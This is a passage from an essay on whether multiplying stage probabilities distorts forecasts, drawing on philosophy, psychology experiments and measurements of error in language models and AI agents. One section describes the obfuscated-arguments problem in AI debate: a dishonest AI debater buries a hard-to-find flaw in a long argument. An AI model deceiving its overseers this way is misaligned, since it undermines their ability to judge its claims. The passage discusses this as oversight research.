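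In his later book, *The Resurrection of God Incarnate*, Swinburne sets the probability of God's existence at one half on general evidence, then adds the historical evidence. He argues that God's existence, the incarnation and the resurrection are then together more probable than God's existence alone was before. He says this result depends entirely on the historical evidence being very improbable if there is no God. The fort example depends on a similar condition. If the chance of finding charred timber and musket balls on a hill without a fort were 20% instead of 1%, the probability of a burned fort after the dig would be only 43%, below the original 50% for a fort of any kind.

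The principle of dwindling probabilities holds when claims are added to fixed evidence, but an investigation usually adds evidence along with claims, so confidence can rise or fall. A forecaster who multiplies stage probabilities can check for the McGrews' problem by asking whether her first factor reflects everything she knows, including what she learned while thinking about the last stage.

### The preface paradox

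The philosopher David Makinson described the preface paradox in 1965. Suppose an author has checked all 500 claims in her book, believes every one, and is 99% sure of each. She should still expect about five errors, and if the errors are independent, the chance that there are none is below 1%. So she writes in the preface that the book surely contains mistakes. She seems perfectly reasonable, yet her beliefs can't all be true, because she believes each claim and also believes that at least one is false.

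The preface paradox is a problem for multi-premise closure, the principle that someone who rationally believes several claims may also believe whatever follows from them together. The book's 500 claims together entail that it has no errors, so the principle would allow an author who rationally believes each claim to believe that too. Plantinga gives a smaller example in a footnote. It is more likely than not that a die will not show a one, and the same is true of every other face. Anyone who added all six predictions to her background knowledge would have to conclude that the die will show no face.

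One response is to give up closure for long lists. Suppose believing a claim means giving it a probability of at least 95%. If the errors are independent, five claims at 99% are jointly about 95.1% likely, so the author may believe all five together, but a sixth lowers the joint probability to about 94.1%, below the threshold. She can then accept every premise of a valid argument and still refuse its conclusion, which seems to let her ignore proofs. By Adams's result, though, this problem is small for short arguments from highly probable premises.

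The alternative is to keep closure and say that the author doesn't believe all 500 claims. Then she would have to give up some belief in chapter one because she wrote a chapter nine on another subject. That seems worse, since she has learned nothing new about chapter one.

What she may assert depends on how she uses the claims. She can state each one where it belongs and rely on a few of them at a time, but she shouldn't say that the book is free of errors or assert something that depends on all 500 being right. A false entry in a reference book usually affects only that entry, while a false step in a 500-step proof may leave the theorem unproved, so an author who expects five errors in such a proof has good reason to doubt the result.

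Swinburne considers a similar case, a page from a serious history of Julius Caesar. He says that whether the whole page is much less probable than its first sentence depends on the evidence and on how well the claims fit together, so "no worthwhile general point can be made". This goes slightly too far, because the bounds on a conjunction still apply. If a page makes 30 claims and each is 99% probable, the probability that all of them are true is at least 70%.

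### Cables and clusters

In 1868 the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce objected to picturing reasoning as a chain, which is no stronger than its weakest link. He thought philosophy should imitate the successful sciences and that its reasoning should resemble a cable, which can hold even if one fibre breaks. Each fibre can be very thin as long as there are many of them and they are closely connected.

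Combining several weak pieces of evidence works well when they are independent. Suppose a conclusion starts at 10%, or odds of 1 to 9, and there are five pieces of evidence for it, each three times as likely to exist if the conclusion is true as if it is false. If they are independent, each one triples the odds, which rise to 27 to 1, or about 96%. Any one of them alone would raise the probability only to 25%. But if the five are newspaper reports that all copy the same press release, they count as one piece of evidence, and the probability rises only to 25%.

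Pieces of evidence are independent here if, once we know whether the conclusion is true, learning about one tells us nothing about the others. A practical test is to look for one mistake that could have produced several of them. Suppose that, if the conclusion were false, there would be a one in ten chance that a single mistake produced all the evidence. Then no amount of such evidence can raise the odds more than tenfold, in this example to 10 to 9, or a probability of about 53%.

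Separate arguments for the same conclusion may themselves be chains of inference. If three such arguments each have a 35% chance of being sound and are independent, there is a 73% chance that at least one is sound. If all three instead rely on a shared premise that has a 70% chance of being true, and are otherwise independent, that chance falls to 61%. Adding more arguments that rely on the premise cannot raise it above 70%.

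Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, drew a related contrast in *Sequence thinking vs. cluster thinking* (GiveWell, 2014). Sequence thinking combines one's best guesses about several questions in a single model and accepts whatever follows. Cluster thinking looks at a decision from several perspectives, such as an explicit calculation, expert opinion and the track record of similar projects, and weighs their conclusions by how robust each perspective is, by which he means roughly how likely it is to survive more information and better thinking.

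His example compares a charity that vaccinates children with one that does research to make space colonisation more likely. The sequence thinker estimates the lives each would save per dollar, then reduces the estimates to account for uncertainty. Cutting the vaccination estimate by 50% twice leaves a quarter of it. Cutting the space estimate by 95%, 75%, 80% and 95% in turn leaves one part in 8,000. The space charity still wins if its original estimate was more than 2,000 times higher, and guesses about future populations can easily make it so. A cluster thinker would give the speculative calculation limited weight however large its result.

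Karnofsky thinks probability estimates based on long lists of conditions are usually too high, the opposite of the error Yudkowsky complained about. He cites the economist Robin Hanson's case for signing up for cryonics, which rests on ten propositions that Hanson considers 50 to 80% likely each. If one of them has a true probability of one in 100,000, or if Hanson has missed an unlikely condition, the whole estimate is far too high. Karnofsky expects missing conditions and overestimated probabilities to make unusual plans look better than they are. The same list can also contain the errors Yudkowsky described, so its length alone doesn't show whether the product is too high or too low.

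Karnofsky supports cluster thinking by pointing out that successful forecasting systems combine several models, and he quotes Silver, who a year later published the six-stage estimate for Trump. This is a good reason to compare a stage-wise estimate with other forecasts of the same event, but a weaker reason to limit how much an argument can count when the stakes are enormous. Karnofsky acknowledges that his approach can have odd results, such as giving equal weight to one charity being better run and to the other's goal being 200 billion times as important. He claims only that cluster thinking leads to better decisions. Someone could use it to choose the vaccination charity without forming a view on how likely space colonisation is, so it can't replace a probability when people need one.

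Counting perspectives has the same problem as the cable when the perspectives share sources. If experts prefer the vaccination charity because similar charities have a good track record, then expert opinion and track record are partly the same evidence. The sequence thinker who deducts 80% for one and 95% for the other may also be counting that evidence twice.

More reasons to expect one event in a chain do not reduce the number of events that must happen. If a candidate has to win six votes in a row, five independent arguments that he will win the fourth may make that win nearly certain, but he still has to win the other five.

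## Measured error in long proofs and machine reasoning

### The constant-error formula

Suppose every step in a chain of inference has the same probability e of being wrong. If errors are independent and nobody repairs them, all n steps are right with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. The chance that the chain contains an error reaches about 50% at 69 steps if e is 1%, and at 693 steps if e is 0.1%.

In 2023 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, used this formula to argue that large language models could not be made reliable. These models write an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, choosing each token based on the ones before it. He reasoned that every token has some chance of making a correct answer impossible, so a long enough answer will almost certainly be wrong. He was still calling these models "doomed" in September 2025, according to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive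 LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*.

Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, finds nothing wrong with the algebra. The argument depends on whether errors in real systems are independent and impossible to recover from. Sawtell-Rickson (2025), in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*, reports that LeCun himself called independence a strong assumption in a 2024 interview.

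The assumption that nobody repairs errors matters at least as much. In the discussion of *Contra LeCun on autoregressive LLMs are doomed*, one commenter points out that a model reasoning in writing can reach a wrong answer, then notice and correct it. Suppose a model goes off track at 1% of steps, but has a 20% chance of recovering at each step after that. Its chance of being on track soon settles at about 95%, however long the answer gets. Without repair, that chance would be 37% after 100 steps and 0.004% after 1,000.

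### Why mathematicians trust long proofs

Mathematicians trust long proofs, even though they make slips and some proofs have thousands of steps, so multiplying the stage probabilities implies that nobody should. Viteri and DeDeo (2020), in *Explosive Proofs of Mathematical Truths*, tried to explain this confidence, a puzzle they trace back to Hume. They took 48 proofs, ranging from the Pythagorean theorem to the four-colour theorem, written for Coq, a program that checks proofs step by step. They turned each one into a network that links every claim to the claims it relies on. They did the same with four human texts: Euclid's geometry, Apollonius on conic sections, Spinoza's *Ethics* and Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Most of the Coq networks have more than 10,000 claims, while the human ones have between 142 and 572.

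In these networks, a few claims each support hundreds of times as many others as the average claim does, so several routes often connect one claim to another. These alternative routes greatly reduce the effect of errors. If each step has a 1% chance of error, a single 20-step chain fails 18% of the time, while two independent 10-step chains to the same conclusion both fail less than 1% of the time.

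Viteri and DeDeo then simulated a reader who starts out slightly inclined to believe each claim, at 75% confidence, and keeps revising each belief in light of the neighbouring ones. Belief passes forward from premises to the claims that follow from them, and backward because a conclusion that looks right is a reason to trust its premises. For example, a proof that 1 + 1 = 2 is better evidence that its axioms are sensible than that the sum is correct.

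Once the error rate per step falls below roughly 10%, the simulated reader's confidence jumps from doubt to near-certainty. Viteri and DeDeo call this an epistemic phase transition, by analogy with water freezing. At an error rate of 1%, belief in the final theorem exceeds 99% in 36 of the 48 Coq proofs, and the lowest figure is 93%. The network for the four-colour theorem has 12,407 claims, and belief in the theorem reaches 98.9%, whereas multiplying the step probabilities would give about 10⁻⁵⁴.

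Wiles's proof reaches only 94%. Viteri and DeDeo think this is partly because he wrote for experts and didn't cite common lemmas every time he used them, which leaves fewer routes in the network. Spinoza's *Ethics*, the only non-mathematical text, is lowest at 91%.

These results do more to explain why mathematicians are confident in proofs than to show that their confidence is justified. The networks come from real proofs, but the error rate is assumed and the reader is simulated. Backward support can also raise confidence in a false theorem that looks plausible, and Viteri and DeDeo warn that a flawed proof could convince mathematicians just as explosively. They had no collection of invalid proofs to test this on. They also found that relying too heavily on backward support can lower confidence, because the reader's belief then depends almost entirely on how plausible the conclusion looked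 at the start.

The jump cannot happen in a simple chain, which has only one route from start to finish. A list like Silver's six stages is a simple chain, so this study gives no reason to raise the product of the stage probabilities. But when many of an argument's claims support one another, the study is a reason not to judge the argument by how many claims it contains.

### What formal checking removes

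When Coq accepts a proof, every inference in it is valid, unless Coq itself has a fault, so ten thousand extra steps add almost no doubt. The remaining doubt is whether the axioms are right and whether the formal statement means what the mathematician intended.

Viteri and DeDeo illustrate their method with a small Coq proof that four is even. The proof defines an even number as either zero or a number two greater than an even number. If someone had typed "one" instead of "zero", Coq would have accepted a proof that five is even. A person has to catch that mistake, but they need to read only the two-line definition, which doesn't get longer when the proof does. With formal checking, doubt about a theorem therefore grows with the number of definitions and assumptions behind it rather than the number of steps in its proof.

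### Counting errors in a running total

Researchers can measure error directly in language models because they can run the same chain hundreds of times. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) tested models on a task that requires no planning or outside knowledge. Each model was given a dictionary that assigned a number from −99 to 99 to each of 100 common words. In every turn, the model received a word and had to look up its number and add it to a running total.

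Nearly all the models tested were almost perfect on the first turn. But even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of getting through 15 turns without a mistake. At a constant 99% accuracy per turn, that chance would not have fallen below 50% until turn 69. So its accuracy must have dropped after the first turn, to an average of about 95% or less per turn.

The drop could have come from the growing length of the conversation or from the models' own earlier mistakes. To separate the two, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the record of earlier turns to contain a chosen share of errors, then measured accuracy at turn 100. Even with a correct record, accuracy was lower than at the start, so length alone reduced it somewhat. Accuracy fell further as they added errors. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect at turn 100 with a correct record, but their accuracy also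 fell when the record contained errors.

Language models are more likely to give a wrong answer after a series of wrong answers, an effect Sinha and colleagues call self-conditioning. They suggest that it happens because models learn to continue a text in the most likely way, and earlier errors in the text make another error a more likely continuation.

Self-conditioning makes errors dependent on one another and reduces the chance of recovering after the first mistake. It can't reduce the chance of a run with no errors, because the model has no earlier errors to imitate in such a run. By the chain rule, the chance of a flawless run depends only on the model's accuracy at each turn when all earlier turns were correct. Suppose that at turn 50 a model is right in 70% of all runs, but in 97% of the runs with no earlier mistake. The factor to use for that turn is 97%.

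Qwen3 models that reason in writing before answering were no less accurate at turn 100 when every earlier answer in the record was wrong. Deleting older turns from the record also helped. Asking models to recheck their earlier totals had mixed results because the checking used up space and introduced new arithmetic mistakes.

In another test, Sinha and colleagues looked for the largest number of words a model could add up in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. The error rates in the last column are what the constant-error formula would imply:

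| Model | Words added in one turn | Implied error rate per word |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 1 in 9,800 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 | 1 in 1,900 |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 1 in 1,700 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 1 in 540 |

At these rates, all four models would score above 99.8% on a test with one word per question, so the difference between them would be hard to see. Across a thousand words, GPT-5 would be right 90% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Pro 16%. The formula LeCun used to argue that long tasks are hopeless also implies that small gains in accuracy per step greatly increase the length a model can manage. The step counts are only a rough guide to how long a chain of reasoning these models could follow, because they are 2025 models and a model doesn't have to add a list of numbers in order.

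Self-conditioning may also matter in more realistic work. Sinha and colleagues read descriptions of failed attempts on three tests of AI agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out tasks. They judged that 20% to 48% of the failures, depending on the test, looked like self-conditioning. This evidence is weaker than the running-total results because they had to decide by hand whether an earlier mistake had caused a later one.

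### Task horizons and half-lives

The research organisation METR tests AI agents on software tasks that people have also done, which gives a rough measure of how long each task takes a person. An agent's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured in human time, that it completes 50% of the time, and its 80% horizon is the length it completes 80% of the time.

Toby Ord, who co-wrote *Probing the Improbable*, found that a formula like (1 − e)ⁿ fits these data. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), he proposed that an agent has a constant hazard rate, meaning that it is equally likely to fail in each minute of a task, with the task's length measured by how long a person would take. The 50% horizon is then a half-life, so an agent that completes half of all one-hour tasks would complete a quarter of two-hour tasks and a sixteenth of four-hour tasks.

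A constant hazard also implies that the 80% horizon should be about a third of the 50% horizon, because three periods at 80% give 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51%. The exact ratio is ln 0.8 / ln 0.5, or about 0.32.

The measured ratios of 80% to 50% horizons are lower than a constant hazard predicts. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25, which Ord considered close enough given the noise. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) reports 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, or ratios of 0.17 to 0.25. On METR's older set of tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 had an 80% horizon of 27 minutes and a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, a ratio of only 0.09. A constant hazard would have predicted an 80% horizon of about 93 minutes.

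People's success rates also depart from a constant hazard. Ord noted that the people METR tested completed about half of the tasks that take an hour and a half, and more than 20% of those that take 12 hours. A constant hazard would predict 0.4% at 12 hours, because the success rate is squared each time the length doubles. Ord mistakenly halved the rate at each doubling and got 6.25%, so the correct figure makes his point about people much stronger.

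By February 2026 Ord had changed his mind. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, he accepted a new analysis of METR's data that allowed the hazard to change during a task. Its parameter k is 1 if the hazard is constant and lower if it falls. k was about 0.6 for AI agents and about 0.37 for people. A k of 0.6 gives a ratio of 0.15 between the two horizons, which is closer to the figure for Claude Opus 4.5 than the 0.32 given by a constant hazard, but still above it. Ord had expected that model to have a k closer to the human value, and was puzzled when it didn't.

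But the ratio can be low even if the hazard stays constant during every task. Suppose an agent's half-life is 18 hours on 60% of the tasks of every length and 30 minutes on the other 40%. Over the whole set, its 80% horizon is 28 minutes and its 50% horizon is 4 hours 46 minutes, almost exactly the figures for Claude Opus 4.5.

The difference between tasks is a shared cause, like the leadership's backing for the bill. If the agent gets through the first hour without failing, the chance that it has a suitable task rises from 60% to 85%, so it is less likely to fail in the next hour. Ord raised this possibility in a footnote to his original paper.

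Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that curves of the kind METR fits can never rule out a rising hazard within each task, however much data is used. A mixture of easier and harder tasks can always account for the apparent fall in hazard. Running the same agent on the same task more than once solves this problem. In the example above, the agent completes half of the tasks that take 4 hours 46 minutes. If all those tasks were alike, it would succeed twice in a row on 25% of them. Because it nearly always fails on the unsuitable tasks, it succeeds twice on 42% instead. Zhao cites an analysis of METR's data in which 83% of sets of repeated runs had either all succeeded or all failed, compared with about 60% expected if the runs were independent.

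Repeated runs can also show whether the hazard rises or falls during a task. If it is constant, an agent is as likely to succeed twice on four-hour tasks as once on an eight-hour task. If two successes on the shorter tasks are more likely, the hazard rises as the task goes on. Zhao applied this test to METR's data and found no model with clear evidence of a falling hazard. All five of the leading models in the older data showed evidence of a rising hazard, as expected if mistakes build up.

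That result is fragile. In METR's newer data, it held for only three of the five leading models that Zhao could test in the same way, and for none of ten when he used only tasks that people had been timed on. It also assumes that a task that takes a person eight hours is like a four-hour task continued for longer, but the data would look the same if long tasks were instead harder in every minute. Zhao's paper is a single-author preprint, and he says that AI assistants did much of the mathematics and that he checked it. The negative result, that the curves can't show a falling hazard within tasks, is easier to trust because it rests on much older mathematics.

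The uncertainty is greatest when people need high reliability. Ord compared two curves that fit METR's data about equally well, and one curve's 99% horizon, the task length at which the success rate is 99%, was a twentieth as long as the other's.

### A million steps without an error

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, tried to avoid the failure predicted by the constant-error formula by correcting mistakes at every step. They used the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution has 1,048,575 moves. A model that makes one error per thousand moves would have about a 10⁻⁴⁵⁶ chance of getting them all right.

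The MAKER system prompts a small language model for one move at a time. Each request contains only the strategy, the current position and the previous move, so there is no long record to cause errors. The system repeats each request until one answer is three votes ahead of every other. It also discards answers that are too long or in the wrong format, because these often indicate that the model's reasoning has gone wrong.

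If a single answer is right with probability p and all the wrong answers agree, the right one reaches a lead of k votes first with this probability:

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)

With one error per thousand and a required lead of three votes, voting selects a wrong move about once in a billion moves, which gives a 99.9% chance of solving the whole puzzle. MAKER solved it without an error. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the task's length, so a task a thousand times longer would need a lead of four votes instead of three.

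Voting depends on the votes' errors being independent. In an early trial, Meyerson and colleagues asked the same model about 10,000 moves twice, and it got no move wrong both times. But in the full run, when they kept the long and badly formatted answers, the first two votes were both wrong on many more moves than independence would predict, and one move took 18 rounds of voting. If the model had given the same wrong answer 60% of the time on a single move, the vote would have got that move right only 23% of the time, and requiring a larger lead would have lowered that rate further.

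Sinha and colleagues also tried voting on their running total, but it helped only slightly, possibly because all their votes came from a model reading the same record of earlier turns, while MAKER's votes began afresh each time.

The Towers of Hanoi is also unusually easy to divide into steps. Meyerson and colleagues supplied the strategy, and every position has one correct next move. They leave tasks where the model must find the strategy itself to future work. A forecaster estimating the chance of a political event has no such strategy, and if asked the same question three times, she will mostly repeat the same mistake.

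### Arguments too long to check

Voting and formal checking only help with steps that some person or program can get right. Some AI researchers hope that debate can help people judge arguments that are beyond them. Two AI systems defend opposing answers in front of a human judge. When one presents a long argument, the other picks out the part it considers wrong. They then argue about smaller and smaller parts of it until they reach a claim small enough for the judge to check. The judge never has to read the whole argument, but the method depends on the honest debater knowing where the flaw is.

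In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported on tests of debate with human debaters and judges. They found that a dishonest debater can often produce an argument with a fatal error that is very hard to locate, which they call the obfuscated arguments problem. BlueDot Narrated's *Debate Update*, an audio version of their post, includes their admission that they had no fix for it.

Suppose, for example, that a dishonest debater claims a certain 600-digit number is prime. The debater divides the possible divisors into 1,000 ranges and makes a separate statement for each range that it contains no divisor. Quick tests can prove that a number isn't prime without revealing what divides it, so the honest debater knows that at least one of the 1,000 statements is false. But for some numbers of this size, no known method can find the divisors in a reasonable time. If exactly one statement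 is false, an honest debater who picks one at random has a 0.1% chance of exposing it.

As far as anyone can tell, each of those 1,000 statements is 99.9% likely to be true, yet the conclusion that needs all of them is certainly false. The constant-error formula would give the conclusion a 37% chance of being true, which is too high because the errors aren't independent. If 999 of the statements are true, the last one must be false.

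In this example the judge could run the quick test, but most disputes have no such test, and the honest debater can only say that there is probably a mistake somewhere. The same objection applies to any long argument, including a sound one. A judge who accepts it will reject good arguments because they are long, but ignoring it will mean accepting bad arguments that are long enough to hide their flaws.

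Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proposed a solution in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025). One system, the prover, breaks its argument into smaller claims. A second, the estimator, gives a probability for each claim but doesn't have to find the flaw. The prover then chooses a claim and says whether the estimator's probability for it is too high or too low, and the debate continues from there.

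In the example of the 600-digit number, the estimator can assign each statement a probability of 99.9%. If the prover picks a statement and challenges its probability as too low, the statement will be true 99.9% of the time, so the prover gains nothing on average. To do better, the prover would have to work out which ranges contain no divisor, which neither it nor the estimator can do. The proof limits the prover's expected gain in each round, then adds up these limits over all the rounds.

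The guarantee for honest provers requires a stable argument, one whose conclusion doesn't become much more or less probable when the estimator's probabilities are slightly off. An argument that needs all of its 100 claims is not stable. If every claim is true but the estimator gives each one a probability of 99% and treats them as independent, the conclusion's probability falls to 37%. An argument that needs only 90 of the 100 would hardly be affected. The theorem therefore offers little help to an honest prover whose only argument is a long list of claims that must all be true.

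## Experiments on judging single stages and whole outcomes

### Whole outcomes judged too probable

A forecaster who refuses to multiply stage probabilities has to judge the whole outcome directly, and people tend to overestimate outcomes that need several things to happen. Bar-Hillel (1973), in *On the subjective probability of compound events*, asked people to choose between a gamble on a single event and a gamble on a combination of several such events. The choices suggested that people judge a combination largely by the probability of its parts. They overestimated combinations in which every part had to happen and underestimated those in which one part was enough.

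For example, if a machine works on 90% of days and its failures are independent, it will work every day of a five-day week 59% of the time and fail at least once 41% of the time. Someone who anchors on the 90% will overestimate the chance of a week without failures and underestimate the chance of a breakdown.

Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, described a more blatant error, the conjunction fallacy, in which people judge two things together to be more probable than one of them alone. They told 142 undergraduates about Linda, who is 31, single, outspoken and bright, and who cared about social justice as a student. Then they asked whether it was more probable that Linda is a bank teller or that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. The second can't be more probable, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, but 85% of the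 students chose it.

Experts also often judged a combination of events more likely than one of those events alone. Tversky and Kahneman had 103 hospital doctors rank the symptoms a patient was likely to have. Across five cases, an average of 91% of them ranked an unlikely symptom combined with a typical one above the unlikely symptom alone. Tversky and Kahneman also tested 115 participants, most of them professional analysts, at a forecasting congress in Istanbul in July 1982. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983, and the other estimated the chance of a suspension and a Russian invasion of Poland. The geometric mean of the answers was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for both events. Adding the invasion as a plausible cause more than tripled the estimate, though both events together cannot be more likely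 than the suspension alone.

Tversky and Kahneman tried to rule out the possibility that people take "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who isn't a feminist. They had 119 other students rate each statement on a nine-point scale, and 82% still rated the combination higher. Of 62 doctors asked how they had read the question, 60 said they had not assumed that a listed symptom was the patient's only one. The error also did not depend on the word "probability". With real money at stake, 65% of 125 students bet on a sequence of die rolls that was identical to another option except for one extra roll at the start.

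A different objection is about one-off events. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer argued that the rules of probability apply only to repeatable events, so that breaking them in a judgement about Linda isn't really a fallacy. Tversky and Kahneman's own results give some support to asking about frequencies instead. They asked students about a health survey of men in British Columbia, and counted how many gave a higher figure for men who were over 55 and had had a heart attack than for men who had had a heart attack:

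| Form of the question | Students | Committed the fallacy |
|---|---|---|
| Percentages | 147 | 65% |
| Percentages, estimating the share over 55 first | 159 | 31% |
| Number of men out of 100 | 117 | 25% |
| Number out of 100, estimating the number over 55 first | 360 | 11% |

But asking for frequencies instead of probabilities doesn't always reduce the conjunction fallacy. *Surprisingly Rational* (Costello and Watts, 2012) analysed answers from 83 people about the weather in Ireland. About half estimated the probability that a day would be, for example, cloudy and cold, and the others estimated how many of 100 random days would be. The two groups committed the fallacy at similar rates, in 49% of answers overall.

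The health survey is decent evidence for splitting an outcome into parts, because the error rate fell by at least half when people had to estimate each part first. Tversky and Kahneman also thought that decomposition and calculation offer some protection against the fallacy. However, they designed their problems to produce it, so the rates don't show how common it is in ordinary forecasting. When they left out Linda's description and called her only a 31-year-old woman, almost everyone got the order right. The fallacy also shows only that two answers are inconsistent. If someone gives 5% to "bank teller" and 15% to "feminist bank teller", the first figure may be too low or the second too high.

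### How the list changes the answer

Splitting an outcome into parts introduces its own errors. In *Fault Trees*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) studied diagrams that sort the ways a system can fail into branches, using the example of a car that fails to start. They found that people were quite insensitive to what a tree left out. If a mechanic's list omits the fuel system, the chance of trouble from "anything else" should rise by the whole chance of fuel trouble, but an insensitive reader will leave it nearly unchanged. People also thought a branch was more important when the tree showed it as two separate branches. Adding detail to the whole tree, or to some of its branches, made little difference.

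Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, proposed that people assign probabilities to descriptions of events, so two descriptions of the same event can get different probabilities. Unpacking a hypothesis means listing specific possibilities that it covers. "The bridge will close this winter" becomes "the bridge will close because of ice, a flood, a crash or something else". Their experiments confirmed that unpacking a hypothesis raises its judged probability, while unpacking the alternative lowers it. The effect was stronger when people judged probabilities than when they judged frequencies.

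A list of failure modes unpacks failure, so it should make failure seem more likely. A list of stages probably makes the outcome seem less likely, since naming six things that must go right also names six places where something can go wrong. (This goes beyond support theory, which isn't about multiplying.) But the Istanbul forecasters show that listing steps can also make an outcome seem more likely, when people read the steps as a story with a plausible cause and give one number at the end. The same six stages might therefore raise an estimate when presented as a scenario and lower it when presented as a checklist.

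Someone who relies on a list of failure modes and doesn't notice that one is missing will think the system safer than it is. For a list of stages, Fischhoff and colleagues' result supports Yudkowsky's worry about omitted routes, but it gives equal reason to worry about omitted obstacles.

Craig Fox and Robert Clemen reported in 2005 that people's probability estimates also drift toward equal shares for whatever categories are listed. If the only categories are "passes" and "fails", equal shares are 50% each. If "fails" is split into "fails for lack of money" and "fails for lack of support", an equal share for "passes" is a third. This drift lowers estimates for stages that are likely to succeed and raises them for unlikely ones. In a list of ten failure modes, an equal share of the failures is 10%, which is too much for a rare fault and too little for the fault that causes most breakdowns.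 Silver's 50% for each of Trump's six stages matches equal shares, though that isn't evidence that he arrived at it this way.

The result may even depend on whether forecasters are asked about success or failure. Support theory implies that the judged probabilities of a claim and its denial add up to 100%. Idson, Krantz and colleagues found totals both above and below 100% in *The Relation between Probability and Evidence Judgment*. If a forecaster gives a stage an 80% chance of succeeding and, asked separately, a 30% chance of failing, the chance that six such stages all succeed is 26% when calculated from her first answer and 12% from her second.

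### Noise and the pull toward the middle

Yudkowsky suspected that people avoid probabilities near 0% and 100%. Costello and Watts think such a tendency could come from random errors of memory. In their model, a person estimates the chance of rain by recalling many days and counting the rainy ones, but she misreads some of the days. Let p be the true share of rainy days and d the chance of misreading any one of them. On average, she counts the rainy days she reads correctly, p(1 − d), plus the dry days she misreads, (1 − p)d. So her average answer is:

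stated probability = (1 − 2d)p + d

If d is 0.1, her average estimate will be 86% when the true probability is 95%, 14% when it is 5%, and 50% when it is 50%.

To test the model, Costello and Watts asked 66 students about combinations of weather. "Cold and windy" days and "cold but not windy" days together make up all cold days, so the estimates for the two should add up to the estimate for cold days. On average, the sums for pairs like this were about 25 percentage points too high. When an event had three parts, the excess was about 49 points. The model implies an excess of d for every part after the first, so both results suggest that d was about 0.25.

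Costello and Watts also checked sums in which the noise should cancel. For any two events, P(A) + P(B) equals P(A and B) + P(A or B), with two estimates on each side. The average difference between the sides was 0.7 points in their first experiment and −3.9 in the second, where a similar check gave +3.8. They averaged the second experiment's two figures and reported −0.01. Averaging makes the fit look better than it is, because errors in opposite directions cancel, but 4 points is still small compared with 25.

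The table shows how noise would affect a stage-wise estimate and a direct one under the model. It assumes six equally likely stages and a d of 0.1, well below the level in the experiment. The third column is the product of the stages' average stated probabilities, and the last column applies the model's formula once to the whole outcome.

| True probability of each stage | True probability of all six | Multiplied estimate | Direct estimate |
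|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 74% | 40% | 69% |
| 80% | 26% | 16% | 31% |
| 70% | 12% | 8% | 19% |
| 50% | 1.6% | 1.6% | 11% |
| 30% | 0.07% | 0.15% | 10% |

When each stage has a true probability of 95%, multiplying underestimates the correct probability by nearly half, as critics of the method say. At 50% it adds no error, and at 30% its answer is about twice the correct one. Noise in the stages therefore pushes the product down only when the true stage probabilities are high. The direct estimate, by contrast, is close to the truth when the outcome is likely, but it gives a one-in-1,400 event a probability of one in ten.

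The multiplied estimate is also lower than the direct one in every row. A forecaster whose multiplied estimate is well below her direct one can conclude that at least one of them is wrong, but she can't tell which from the difference alone.

When each stage is likely, dividing the problem into more stages increases the error. If a forecaster divides an outcome with a 74% chance into three stages, noise in her estimates lowers their product to 56%. The product falls to 40% with six stages and 21% with twelve. Splitting a stage in two can expose this mistake, but asking for the chance of failure as well as success can't, because noisy answers of 86% for success and 14% for failure still add up to 100%.

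Adding up estimates for separate failure modes has the same problem. If a system can fail in five mutually exclusive ways, each with a 2% chance, its total chance of failure is 10%. With d at 0.1, the average estimate for each failure mode is 11.6%, and the five add up to 58%. A direct estimate of the total chance of failure would average 18%.

These figures are illustrations, and several results don't fit the model behind them. Costello and Watts limit the model to unconditional probabilities, but the later probabilities in a stage-wise estimate are conditional. Judging a conditional probability may involve more steps and more kinds of error than judging an unconditional one.

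Random noise also can't explain the answers to the Linda problem. In the model, the average estimate for "bank teller and feminist" can't exceed the average for "bank teller", so at most about half of the students should rate the combination higher. But 82% of those who used the nine-point scale did, and their mean ratings were 5.6 for the combination and 3.5 for "bank teller". Tversky and Kahneman had already said in 1983 that the evidence didn't seem to support the view that people's beliefs are coherent but disturbed by error.

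A fixed d of 0.1 would also keep average estimates between 10% and 90%. But the Istanbul forecasters' typical answers were below 1%, on a scale that offered choices that low. Kelly, the most hopeful person on Kaufman's bus, ended with a 65% chance of success after 24 questions. If her estimates had averaged at most 90% per question, their product would have averaged at most 8%. The noise must therefore vary a lot between people, subjects and ways of answering, so applying the formula backwards with a standard value of d is not a sound way to correct a forecast.

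It also poorly explains Silver's estimates for his six stages. If Trump's true chance of passing each stage had been 70%, a d of 0.1 would have lowered the estimates only to about 66%. To get from 70% to 50%, Silver must have made some other mistake, such as trusting the wrong evidence or failing to condition on the earlier stages.

### Multiplied and direct estimates compared

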